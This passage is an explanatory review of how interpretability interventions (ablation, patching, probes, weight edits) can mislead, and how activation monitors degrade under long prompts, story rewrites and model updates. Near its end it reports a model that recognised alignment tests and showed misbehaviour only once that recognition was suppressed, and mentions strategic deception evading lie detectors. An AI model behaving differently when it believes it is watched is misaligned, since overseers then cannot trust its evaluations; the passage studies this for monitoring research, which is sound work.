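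In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment with a truthfulness probe, neither prediction nor sensitivity worked well alone. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and then by the gradient of the model's True/False answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, although fewer than one would be expected by chance. The table shows the effect of removing 16 features chosen in different ways, or the whole probe direction.

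| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and strength of activation | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The first row shows that this probe had found a direction with a real effect. Removing the features most aligned with it did little, even though this took away 13.9% of the length of the activation vector. Removing the features high on both lists took away only 5.7% and flipped twice as many answers. Removing more features sometimes had less effect. For the features high on both lists, the flip rate reached 31% with 96 features removed but fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

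Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in the second row only by how much they contribute to the probe's reading, without using any information about the model's output. That contribution depends on both a feature's direction and how strongly it activates. Removing these features flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole probe direction, and about three times as many as removing the features with the largest gradients. A feature can align perfectly with the probe, or have a large gradient, and still be close to zero on nearly every input, so removing it changes almost nothing. The low flip rate for the most aligned features is therefore mostly a result of ranking them by direction alone, and is poor evidence that predictive features have no effect.

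## When do interventions mislead?

Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from an edit that changes nothing, for example because the features they removed were hardly active. An edit that works can also mislead them, because it may set off a process that never happens in the unedited model.

### Causes that cover for each other

Interventions can mislead when an effect has several causes and each would have been enough alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time would find that neither broke it. Aaron Mueller argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most intervention tests on neural networks miss overdetermined causes in the same way.

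If two signals feed an OR gate in a network and both are on, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so Mueller recommends switching signals on as well as off. He knew of no confirmed case of this in a large language model. The effects of components that push the output in the same direction usually add up, so removing one measurably reduces the total effect.

Researchers have better evidence of backups that take effect only when the main cause is missing, as if Billy threw only after Suzy had missed. The best-known example is the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. This compensation is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how common it is in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They compared an attention head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token with the fall in that logit when they replaced the head's output with its output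 on unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed such a gap on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so replacing the head's output improved the prediction.

Some self-repair happens without any other component responding. Before computing logits, the model divides the final residual stream vector by a measure of its length. Removing a head usually shortens this vector, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger than before. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shortens the vector by 2%. The new logit is 9.5/0.98, or about 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this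 rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that the backups do not switch on at all. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried more than half of the verdict. They varied the strength λ of the core's true/false signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of them the contribution $E$ fitted a sloping line:

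$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

For example, a neuron with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on an ordinary run, which works against the verdict, and 0.5 when the core's signal is removed. Someone who compared only these two runs would think that a backup had switched on, although the neuron followed the same rule in both. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well (explaining 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model), whereas a backup that switched on at a threshold would have produced a bend.

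Of the 68, 52 opposed the core in this way and 16 reinforced it. That ratio may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues picked candidates that promote or suppress words about truth. But the explanation fits an earlier result on how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in that task to two heads that lower the scores of words the model is already predicting. When researchers remove the name movers, these heads have less to suppress. If most self-repair works like this, an ablation correctly measures a component's total effect, including its effect through the parts that oppose it, but it is a mistake to read that total as the component's direct effect.

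Researchers can find compensating components by ablating twice. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes removing the known components first, then looking for others whose removal now matters more than before. This method recovered the known backups in GPT-2 small. Backups are not universal, though. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, repeated the search, and found no compact replacement. They could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

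Mueller describes a similar difficulty with chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In a network, A can change B and B can change the output, even though changing A doesn't change the output. A search that keeps only signals with an effect on the output will therefore miss some of the signals that produce the ones it keeps. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a "next number" feature with no apparent cause. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found features for single numbers feeding features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

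### Waking a dormant pathway

Researchers often choose a single direction to patch by training it until swapping activations along it changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this training can succeed even in a part of the model that plays almost no role in the task.

A patch along a direction changes the output only if the two inputs differ along that direction and later layers respond to changes along it. One component of the direction can meet the first condition while another meets the second. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second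 would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

We now patch the run on input 1 with the run on input 5, along the direction halfway between the first and second values. The runs differ along this direction because of the first value. The patch moves both values by 2, so the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third value would give the same output, even though the patch leaves that value unchanged.

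An MLP layer in GPT-2 small can contain many such directions. It maps 3,072 activations to a 768-dimensional output, so the activations can vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without changing that output. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. Both were meant to encode which of two names came first in an indirect-object prompt. Earlier path patching had found no significant role for that MLP. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one makes the wrong name more likely than the correct one.

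| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction does not affect the MLP's output or, in the residual stream, the name movers. In the MLP, most of the intervention's effect depended on this part. Swapping the MLP's entire activation, including the trained direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. Two routes whose effects normally cancel could also produce this pattern, but Makelov and colleagues found it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair. They also found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

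Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the training method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that even the third value in the three-value network fails the test. If we remove the disconnected part of its direction, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. If we then stretch the shortened direction back to length 1, as the original code did, the patch gives 5 again, contrary to their claim that this would widen the gap. But the misleading direction then gives 5 too, so they are right that the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network.

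Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They say they would have concluded from the 4.2% result that they had found nothing. In other experiments, Makelov and colleagues used the same kind of patch to change a model's answers to factual questions. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions was trained on a single pair of facts and would probably not work on others.

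The two sides agree on most of the facts. Pushing along the trained direction changes the output, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model. But this is poor evidence that the model uses the direction, because the training also succeeds with random weights. Researchers can guard against being misled by patching the whole component for comparison, and by working in the residual stream, which carries everything passed on at that token position.

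### Activations the model never produces

A patch can push a model's activations outside their natural range even when each patched value is within the normal range for its neuron. Suppose a model's activations on two neurons always fall within a circle of radius 1. If we take the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1), the patched activation is (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, with enough swaps of this kind, some will land outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the neurons' axes. In language models, they found shifts away from natural activations with three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping trained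 directions.

Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but does damage if it activates a normally inactive pathway, particularly when the output then agrees with the researcher's hypothesis. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts in a seven-billion-parameter model by penalising them while training the direction, without making the swaps less accurate.

Ablation raises the same problem, because something has to take the place of the removed value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the false information that the replacement introduces, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or leave it with contradictory signals. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace component $A$ with whichever constant does the least harm:

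$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, A := a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x; A := a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this optimal ablation of a typical component did 33.0% as much damage as inserting the component's average, 17.7% as much as inserting a random sample and 11.1% as much as inserting zero. All four replacements delete the same information, since none depends on the current input. So for a typical component, at least two-thirds of the damage measured with the older methods came from the inserted value.

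Li and Janson choose the best constant only for its low loss, so the model may never produce that value. An engineer who plans to set a component to zero should still test the effect of doing so.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an intervention whose result depended on the replacement value. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had no effect, and the result held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model relied on a constant contribution from these neurons rather than on information about a particular capital.

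Whether researchers set components to zero or to their average values seems to matter less for whole circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the two methods reduced accuracy by similar amounts across tasks. An average can also be an unnatural value, so this similarity does not rule out spoofing with either method.

### Features that overlap

When we push a feature A by an amount δ, any other feature in the same layer whose direction is not at right angles to A moves too. If the directions $v_A$ and $v_B$ have length 1, the strength of B changes by

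$$\delta\,(v_A \cdot v_B)$$

No layer has computed B from A here, but later layers that read B will still respond, and the researcher will attribute their response to A.

SAEs have far more features than the model has dimensions, so some features must overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, worked with 65,536 features in Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They cite the Welch bound, a mathematical limit which implies that one feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 65,536/2,304 − 1 ≈ 27.4 on average. Spread evenly, this is an overlap of only about 0.02 with each of the others, but together the unintended changes would be about five times as large as the intended one (√27.4 ≈ 5.2). An SAE that keeps only the strongest few features would discard most of these small changes, so most of the harm comes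 from pairs of features that overlap strongly.

Miller and colleagues trained the SAE with a penalty on overlap and then retrained the model around it. The retrained model was no less accurate on school mathematics problems. In one example, they swapped the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model correctly solved the same problem with Aquaman in place of Mike. But clean edits in the retrained model don't show that the same edits would be clean in the original. For an existing model, researchers can calculate the overlap between A and B in advance and subtract its contribution before concluding that A affects B.

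### Several explanations that pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that rival explanations of a network can pass the same intervention test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 535.8 different ways. They then took two rival algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where swapping activations had exactly the effects the algorithm predicts, finding 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

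The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the number did not clearly fall further beyond four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they may allow fewer explanations than these toy networks suggest. Claiming that "the network computes XOR this way" requires a unique explanation, though Méloux and colleagues accept that only predicting or controlling a network may not.

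Yavuz ran a similar check on pretrained language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz chose groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models, replaced their activations with those from an easier question whose answer was "Simba", and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen3-1.7B. On similar questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 cases in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

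The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so any subset with a large enough total effect could change the answer. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its original answer. These subsets are therefore not necessarily rival mechanisms, and it would be a mistake to call any one of them "the" circuit.

Interchange interventions are supposed to be stricter, because the algorithm must predict the result of every swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) showed that this strictness depends on how the researcher translates between activations and the algorithm's variables. Most researchers use a linear translation, in which each variable corresponds to a direction or subspace. If any translation is allowed, every network matches every algorithm perfectly under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different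 activations. The activations then identify the input, so a flexible enough translation can compute whatever value the algorithm needs.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights, which cannot do the indirect-object task. With a powerful translation, the swaps still matched the algorithm 100% of the time. Restricting the translation to linear maps avoids the problem, but the result then depends on the assumption that the model stores its variables linearly, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't always. Reporting how well the same kind of translation does on an untrained copy of the model would help. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler translations could achieve a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity required may be more informative about a model than the score.

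### Finding a fact and editing it

Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and then edited facts with ROME, a method that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results did not predict which layers were best to edit, and that ROME could change a fact even in layers where the tracing had not located it.

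Makelov and colleagues offer dormant pathways as an explanation. They showed that a ROME edit is approximately the same as an intervention on a single direction in the MLP's activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention stopped working, scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a new route through almost any MLP in the middle of the model, whether or not that MLP helped to recall the fact. This may also partly explain why edits often fail to carry over to related facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still output that the tower overlooks the Seine. Mueller suggests that redundant causes, which tracing misses, could also explain some of the mismatch.

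Both findings are compatible with the causal tracing results, because restoring an activation shows where information about the fact can recover the answer, while editing shows where a change can produce a new one.

### Does an intervention always answer a causal question?

Most of these experiments gave a correct answer to a different question from the one the researchers had in mind.

| Experiment | What it shows | What researchers wanted to know |
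|---|---|---|
| Removing a head that other components make up for | The effect once the rest of the model has responded | What the head contributes on an ordinary run |
| Patching a trained direction in an MLP | That a push along it can change the output | Whether the model uses it |
| Setting neurons to zero | What the model does when it receives zeros | What information the neurons carry |
| Pushing a feature that overlaps with others | The effect of moving all of them | The effect of moving one |
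| Patching one group of neurons | That the group is enough to change the answer | Whether it is the only such group |
| Editing an MLP's weights | That a change there can install a new fact | Where the model stores the old one |

Each result in the middle column is causal, and a better-chosen experiment will often get closer to the result in the right column. Forecasting alone can't establish any result in either column. In the three-value network $(x, 0, x)$, the first and third values forecast the output equally well, even though the network doesn't use the first. The second value is always 0, so it can't forecast the output, but raising it by 1 raises the output by 2. Changing one value at a time shows how the three differ in their effect on the output.

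The exception is the interchange test with an unrestricted translation. Each swap still affects the output, but the translation can select whichever activation produces the desired result, so a perfect score is not evidence of which algorithm the network follows. Interventions are therefore still better evidence than probes for claims (b) and (c), about what happens when a signal changes. For claim (d), about what the signal means, a swap through an unrestricted translation is no better evidence than a probe.

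## What can a forecasting result support, and what should be reported with it?

Researchers can use a finding that feature A forecasts feature B without knowing what would happen if someone changed A. They can use it to describe what regularly happens inside a model, to warn of a behaviour, or to choose which signals to patch.

*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) is an example of description. It presents small models that use a language model's activations on a prompt to forecast its activations during the answer. Probes trained on real answer activations could still predict the model's behaviour when given the forecasts instead. This worked better than predicting behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, though sometimes only slightly. The result shows that some information about the answer is available before the model produces its first word, but does not show which of the prompt's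 activations the model uses.

### Warnings

A weather forecast is useful to a farmer even though it has no effect on the weather. Similarly, a warning signal in a language model only has to rise reliably before the behaviour, early enough for someone to act. That person will usually block the request or check the answer rather than change the signal, so the effect of changing it doesn't matter.

A forecast can also support some decisions inside a system. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes gave a more accurate measure of a model's confidence in its predictions than the probabilities the model wrote. The researchers could use this measure to decide whether the model should answer at once, reason further or look something up. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes predicted whether a model's current answer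 was correct, so that the model could stop reasoning early.

A signal can detect a behaviour well but too late to serve as a warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes meant to raise an alarm before a language model gets stuck in a loop. On Apertus and Llama models, the probes raised the alarm before most loops. On a Mistral model, they detected 99% of the loops, but usually after the loop had begun. So a report on a warning signal should include how long before the event the alarm goes off, and how often random alarms would have come in time.

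### When the inputs or the model change

A warning that relies on a common cause can fail when the inputs change, even if the model stays the same. In the small network we worked through by hand, A = u + w, and layer 2 adds C = u to B without reading A. A forecast of the result that uses 0.8 × A in place of C has an error variance of 0.2, compared with 1 if we ignore A. Those figures assume that w has a variance of 0.25. If new inputs change this variance to $v$, the error variance of the same forecast becomes

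$$0.2^2 + 0.8^2\,v = 0.04 + 0.64\,v$$

When $v = 4$ the error variance is 2.6, so we would do better to ignore A. A forecast based on C would still be exact, because layer 2 still adds C to B.

Warnings can also fail simply because a prompt is long. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes suit this job because they read activations the model has already computed, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a language model check each prompt. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 13.69% of these requests in short prompts, but 99.13% of those placed among long stretches of code, where a few suspicious tokens hardly affect the average.

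The remedy did not depend on whether the signal was causal. A probe that used the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed only 3.03% of the long attacks, although the researchers had trained it only on short prompts. But it missed 42.46% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. We therefore can't conclude much from one error rate unless we know which inputs it was measured on.

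Further training can change the direction in which a model encodes a signal. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, updated the models and retested the unchanged probes. Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of tests after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, and in 43–54% of tests after various kinds of fine-tuning. Probes for personal information were affected most. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction.

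A monitor can stop working as intended even if its AUC doesn't change. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. Across 18 such comparisons using publicly released models, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no probe's AUC changed by more than 0.0058. AUC barely changed because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim report resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts in nine of the comparisons, and in all nine the false-alarm rate returned to its target.

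### Is it enough that a method works?

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind argues for judging methods by their results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains why it stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now works on "proxy tasks", which have measurable results and are chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal.

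The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had to intervene to find this, even though they didn't need a full account of how the model recognises tests, so the pragmatic position does not justify relying on forecasts alone.

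Proxy tasks can also show that an idea is wrong. The team expected probes built from a few SAE features to work better than ordinary probes on new kinds of input, but they mostly didn't. The team also warns against trusting a proxy too much. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the goal. In the small network, forecasts from A and from C are both accurate while w is small. We can predict which forecast will stay accurate when w changes only if we know that layer 2 reads C.

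Attempts to use this idea outside interpretability have been disappointing. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks on tables of data about people, hospitals and colleges. To predict diabetes, for example, they compared models that used only probable causes, such as education and past smoking, with models that used everything, including probable effects such as high blood pressure. When they tested the models on a different population, the ones that used everything were more accurate in all 16 tasks.

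Nastl and Hardt point out that this does not contradict the theory, because the theory assumes that the data include all the direct causes, and it guarantees only the smallest worst-case error under arbitrarily large changes. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) adds that the relationship between some of the supposed causes and the outcome changed between populations, which violates the theory's assumptions. The theory is therefore little help to someone who can't check those assumptions.

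How much it helps to know the mechanism depends largely on the size of the change. In the small network, the variance of w can grow sixfold, to 1.5, before the forecast from A becomes worse than one that ignores A. For changes this small, success on a good test set may be enough. Knowing the mechanism matters more when we can't test the conditions we care about, such as a future model trained in a different way.

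### Screening candidates for patching

Suppose we have 1,000 features, each at a different depth in the network. An earlier feature can affect a later one, so the number of possible connections is

$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

We rank these pairs using forecasts, keep the best 500 and patch each one. Patching removes false links from the list, but we learn nothing about the 499,000 pairs we rejected unless we also patch a random sample of them.

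Say we patch 300 rejected pairs and none shows an effect. If a fraction $p$ of the rejected pairs were real connections, the chance of finding none in 300 would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So about 1% of the rejected pairs, or some 5,000, could still be real connections. Even if all 500 pairs we kept are real, the screen might have found only about one connection in eleven.

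To lower the bound to 500 missed connections, we would have to patch about 3,000 rejected pairs without finding an effect. The calculation also assumes that patching reveals every real connection. If it detects only 80% of them, because of the prompts we chose or the minimum effect size we count, the bound for 300 pairs rises to about 6,200.

We could skip the screen in this example, since changing one feature per run would cover all 499,500 connections in 999 runs for each pair of prompts. Screening saves more runs when there are hundreds of thousands of features, or when we want direct effects and have to hold different signals fixed for each connection.

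The same two steps, screening broadly and then checking more carefully, also work with estimates from attribution patching. Zhang and Wang applied their more exact correction only to the 7–19% of components whose estimates looked unreliable, which reduced the median error by 10–30%. Kramár and colleagues (2024) used random groups of components to put an upper bound on the size of effects that the estimates missed. A bound on size is often more useful than a bound on number, since 5,000 missed connections may not matter if all are tiny.

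### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table lists the least evidence that would support each of four common claims, and a control that could expose a mistake.

| Claim | Least sufficient evidence | Control that could expose a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A forecasts B | A's past reduces the error on new text, beyond B's own past and the listed controls | Use A's values from unrelated texts at the same token positions. If the improvement remains, it comes from position and not from A. |
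| A affects B | Patching A with a value from another real input changes what later layers add to B | Change random directions by the same amount. If B changes as much, the effect is not specific to A. |
| The behaviour depends on A | Replacing A with realistic values changes the behaviour on ordinary inputs | Replace other features of similar strength. If the behaviour changes as much, the edit may just be damaging the model. |
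| A is the mechanism | Swapping A produces the outputs that a stated algorithm predicts on new inputs, and a search finds no other route | Repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If it succeeds there too, the match is not evidence of a mechanism. |

Evidence for one row doesn't automatically establish the rows above it. For example, in the small network where C and K cancelled, C affected Y without helping to forecast it. The last row is much harder to support than the others because no search covers every possible route. A researcher whose swaps succeed can usually claim to have found one mechanism, but can rarely rule out others.

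Negative results also need controls. Before concluding that the behaviour doesn't depend on A, we should check that the edit was large enough to matter and that no other part of the network compensated for it. We can check the edit's size by making an equally large change to a signal already known to affect the behaviour.

### What papers leave out

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for their causal conclusions to follow. A paper that uses activation patching, for example, might assume that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu argue that papers often report a performance score, such as how much of a behaviour a circuit retains, as if it could replace these assumptions.

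They chose ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. One person coded each paper on four points:

- **Type of claim.** Two abstracts made explicit causal claims without naming the basis for them, and eight made implicit ones.
- **Assumptions.** None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some of them and four stated none.
- **Tests.** None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted the claim, though three included a partial check.
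- **Substitution.** Five papers used a performance score in place of stated assumptions, three did so partly, and two kept them apart.

Two people then independently coded 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a score, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (0.26, where 0 is chance) and moderately on substitution (0.43).

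The larger sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would almost never contain a section on assumptions, so it is unsurprising that the coders found none in 30. Lin and Liu also picked the ten papers by hand and acknowledge that these papers cannot show how common the problem is.

Some of Lin and Liu's coding also looks harsh. They recorded no test of assumptions in Wang and colleagues' paper on indirect objects, and they criticize it for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised only later. But Wang and colleagues looked for heads missing from their circuit and found the backup name movers. That comes close to testing whether the circuit is complete, the first assumption Lin and Liu list for activation patching.

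Their proposal does not depend on the exact counts. They want a paper to:

- state in the abstract whether it claims causation or association;
- name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them;
- test each core assumption, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were wrong.

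Lin and Liu recognise that authors might fill such a section with boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for real tests. For a forecasting result, a short section could list the layers, token positions, lags, controls and source of the text, report the improvement on new text, and name the common cause most likely to remain uncontrolled.

### Claims that others can check

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want researchers to keep checking results after publication. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, failed experiments and criticism, with revisable guidelines and a record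 of which claims depend on which assumptions. Their early suggestions include following every probe with an intervention and running each method on a random model. They have not tested whether the platform would work, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

Checking a result also requires its code and data. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reruns interpretability experiments and compares the results with the written report. Of the 30 projects they tried it on, over 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, and 80% had at least one inconsistency or other coherence failure. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had found, plus 51 that the experts had missed. When it could not run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%, which shows how much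 a reviewer can miss by reading only the paper. The failure rates don't describe the published literature, since AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects and some failures were as minor as a missing software package.

### When only recordings are available

Researchers who have saved activations but can't run the model, for example because a company owns it, can still establish that A forecasts B. They can also use the order of computation to rule out some causal claims, since A cannot affect B if B is in an earlier layer, or in the same layer at a later token.

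For the remaining pairs, researchers should report the forecast with several sets of controls, including the token itself, its position and features from lower layers. If A no longer helps predict B once a control is added, that control may be a common cause, but it may also be a copy of A or a step between A and B. Researchers can also test the forecast on different kinds of text. A relationship that changes with the kind of text may come from a common cause. A stable relationship is somewhat better evidence that A affects B, but a common cause could still be present in all the texts.

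It also helps to work out how strong an unrecorded common cause would have to be to explain a forecasting result. Suppose that, in a linear model, A has a correlation of $r$ with the part of B that the controls don't explain. To fully explain this link, a common cause's correlations with A and with that part of B must multiply to $r$. If $r$ is 0.1, two correlations of 0.32 are enough, and a network could easily contain such a signal. If $r$ is 0.89, as it is for A in the small network, both correlations must be at least 0.89. C meets this condition, although it sounds demanding.

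A better option is to ask whoever has the model to run a small number of patches. The researchers could send their strongest candidates mixed with randomly chosen pairs, without saying which are which. Even a few hundred patches would show whether the forecasts pick out real connections more often than chance.
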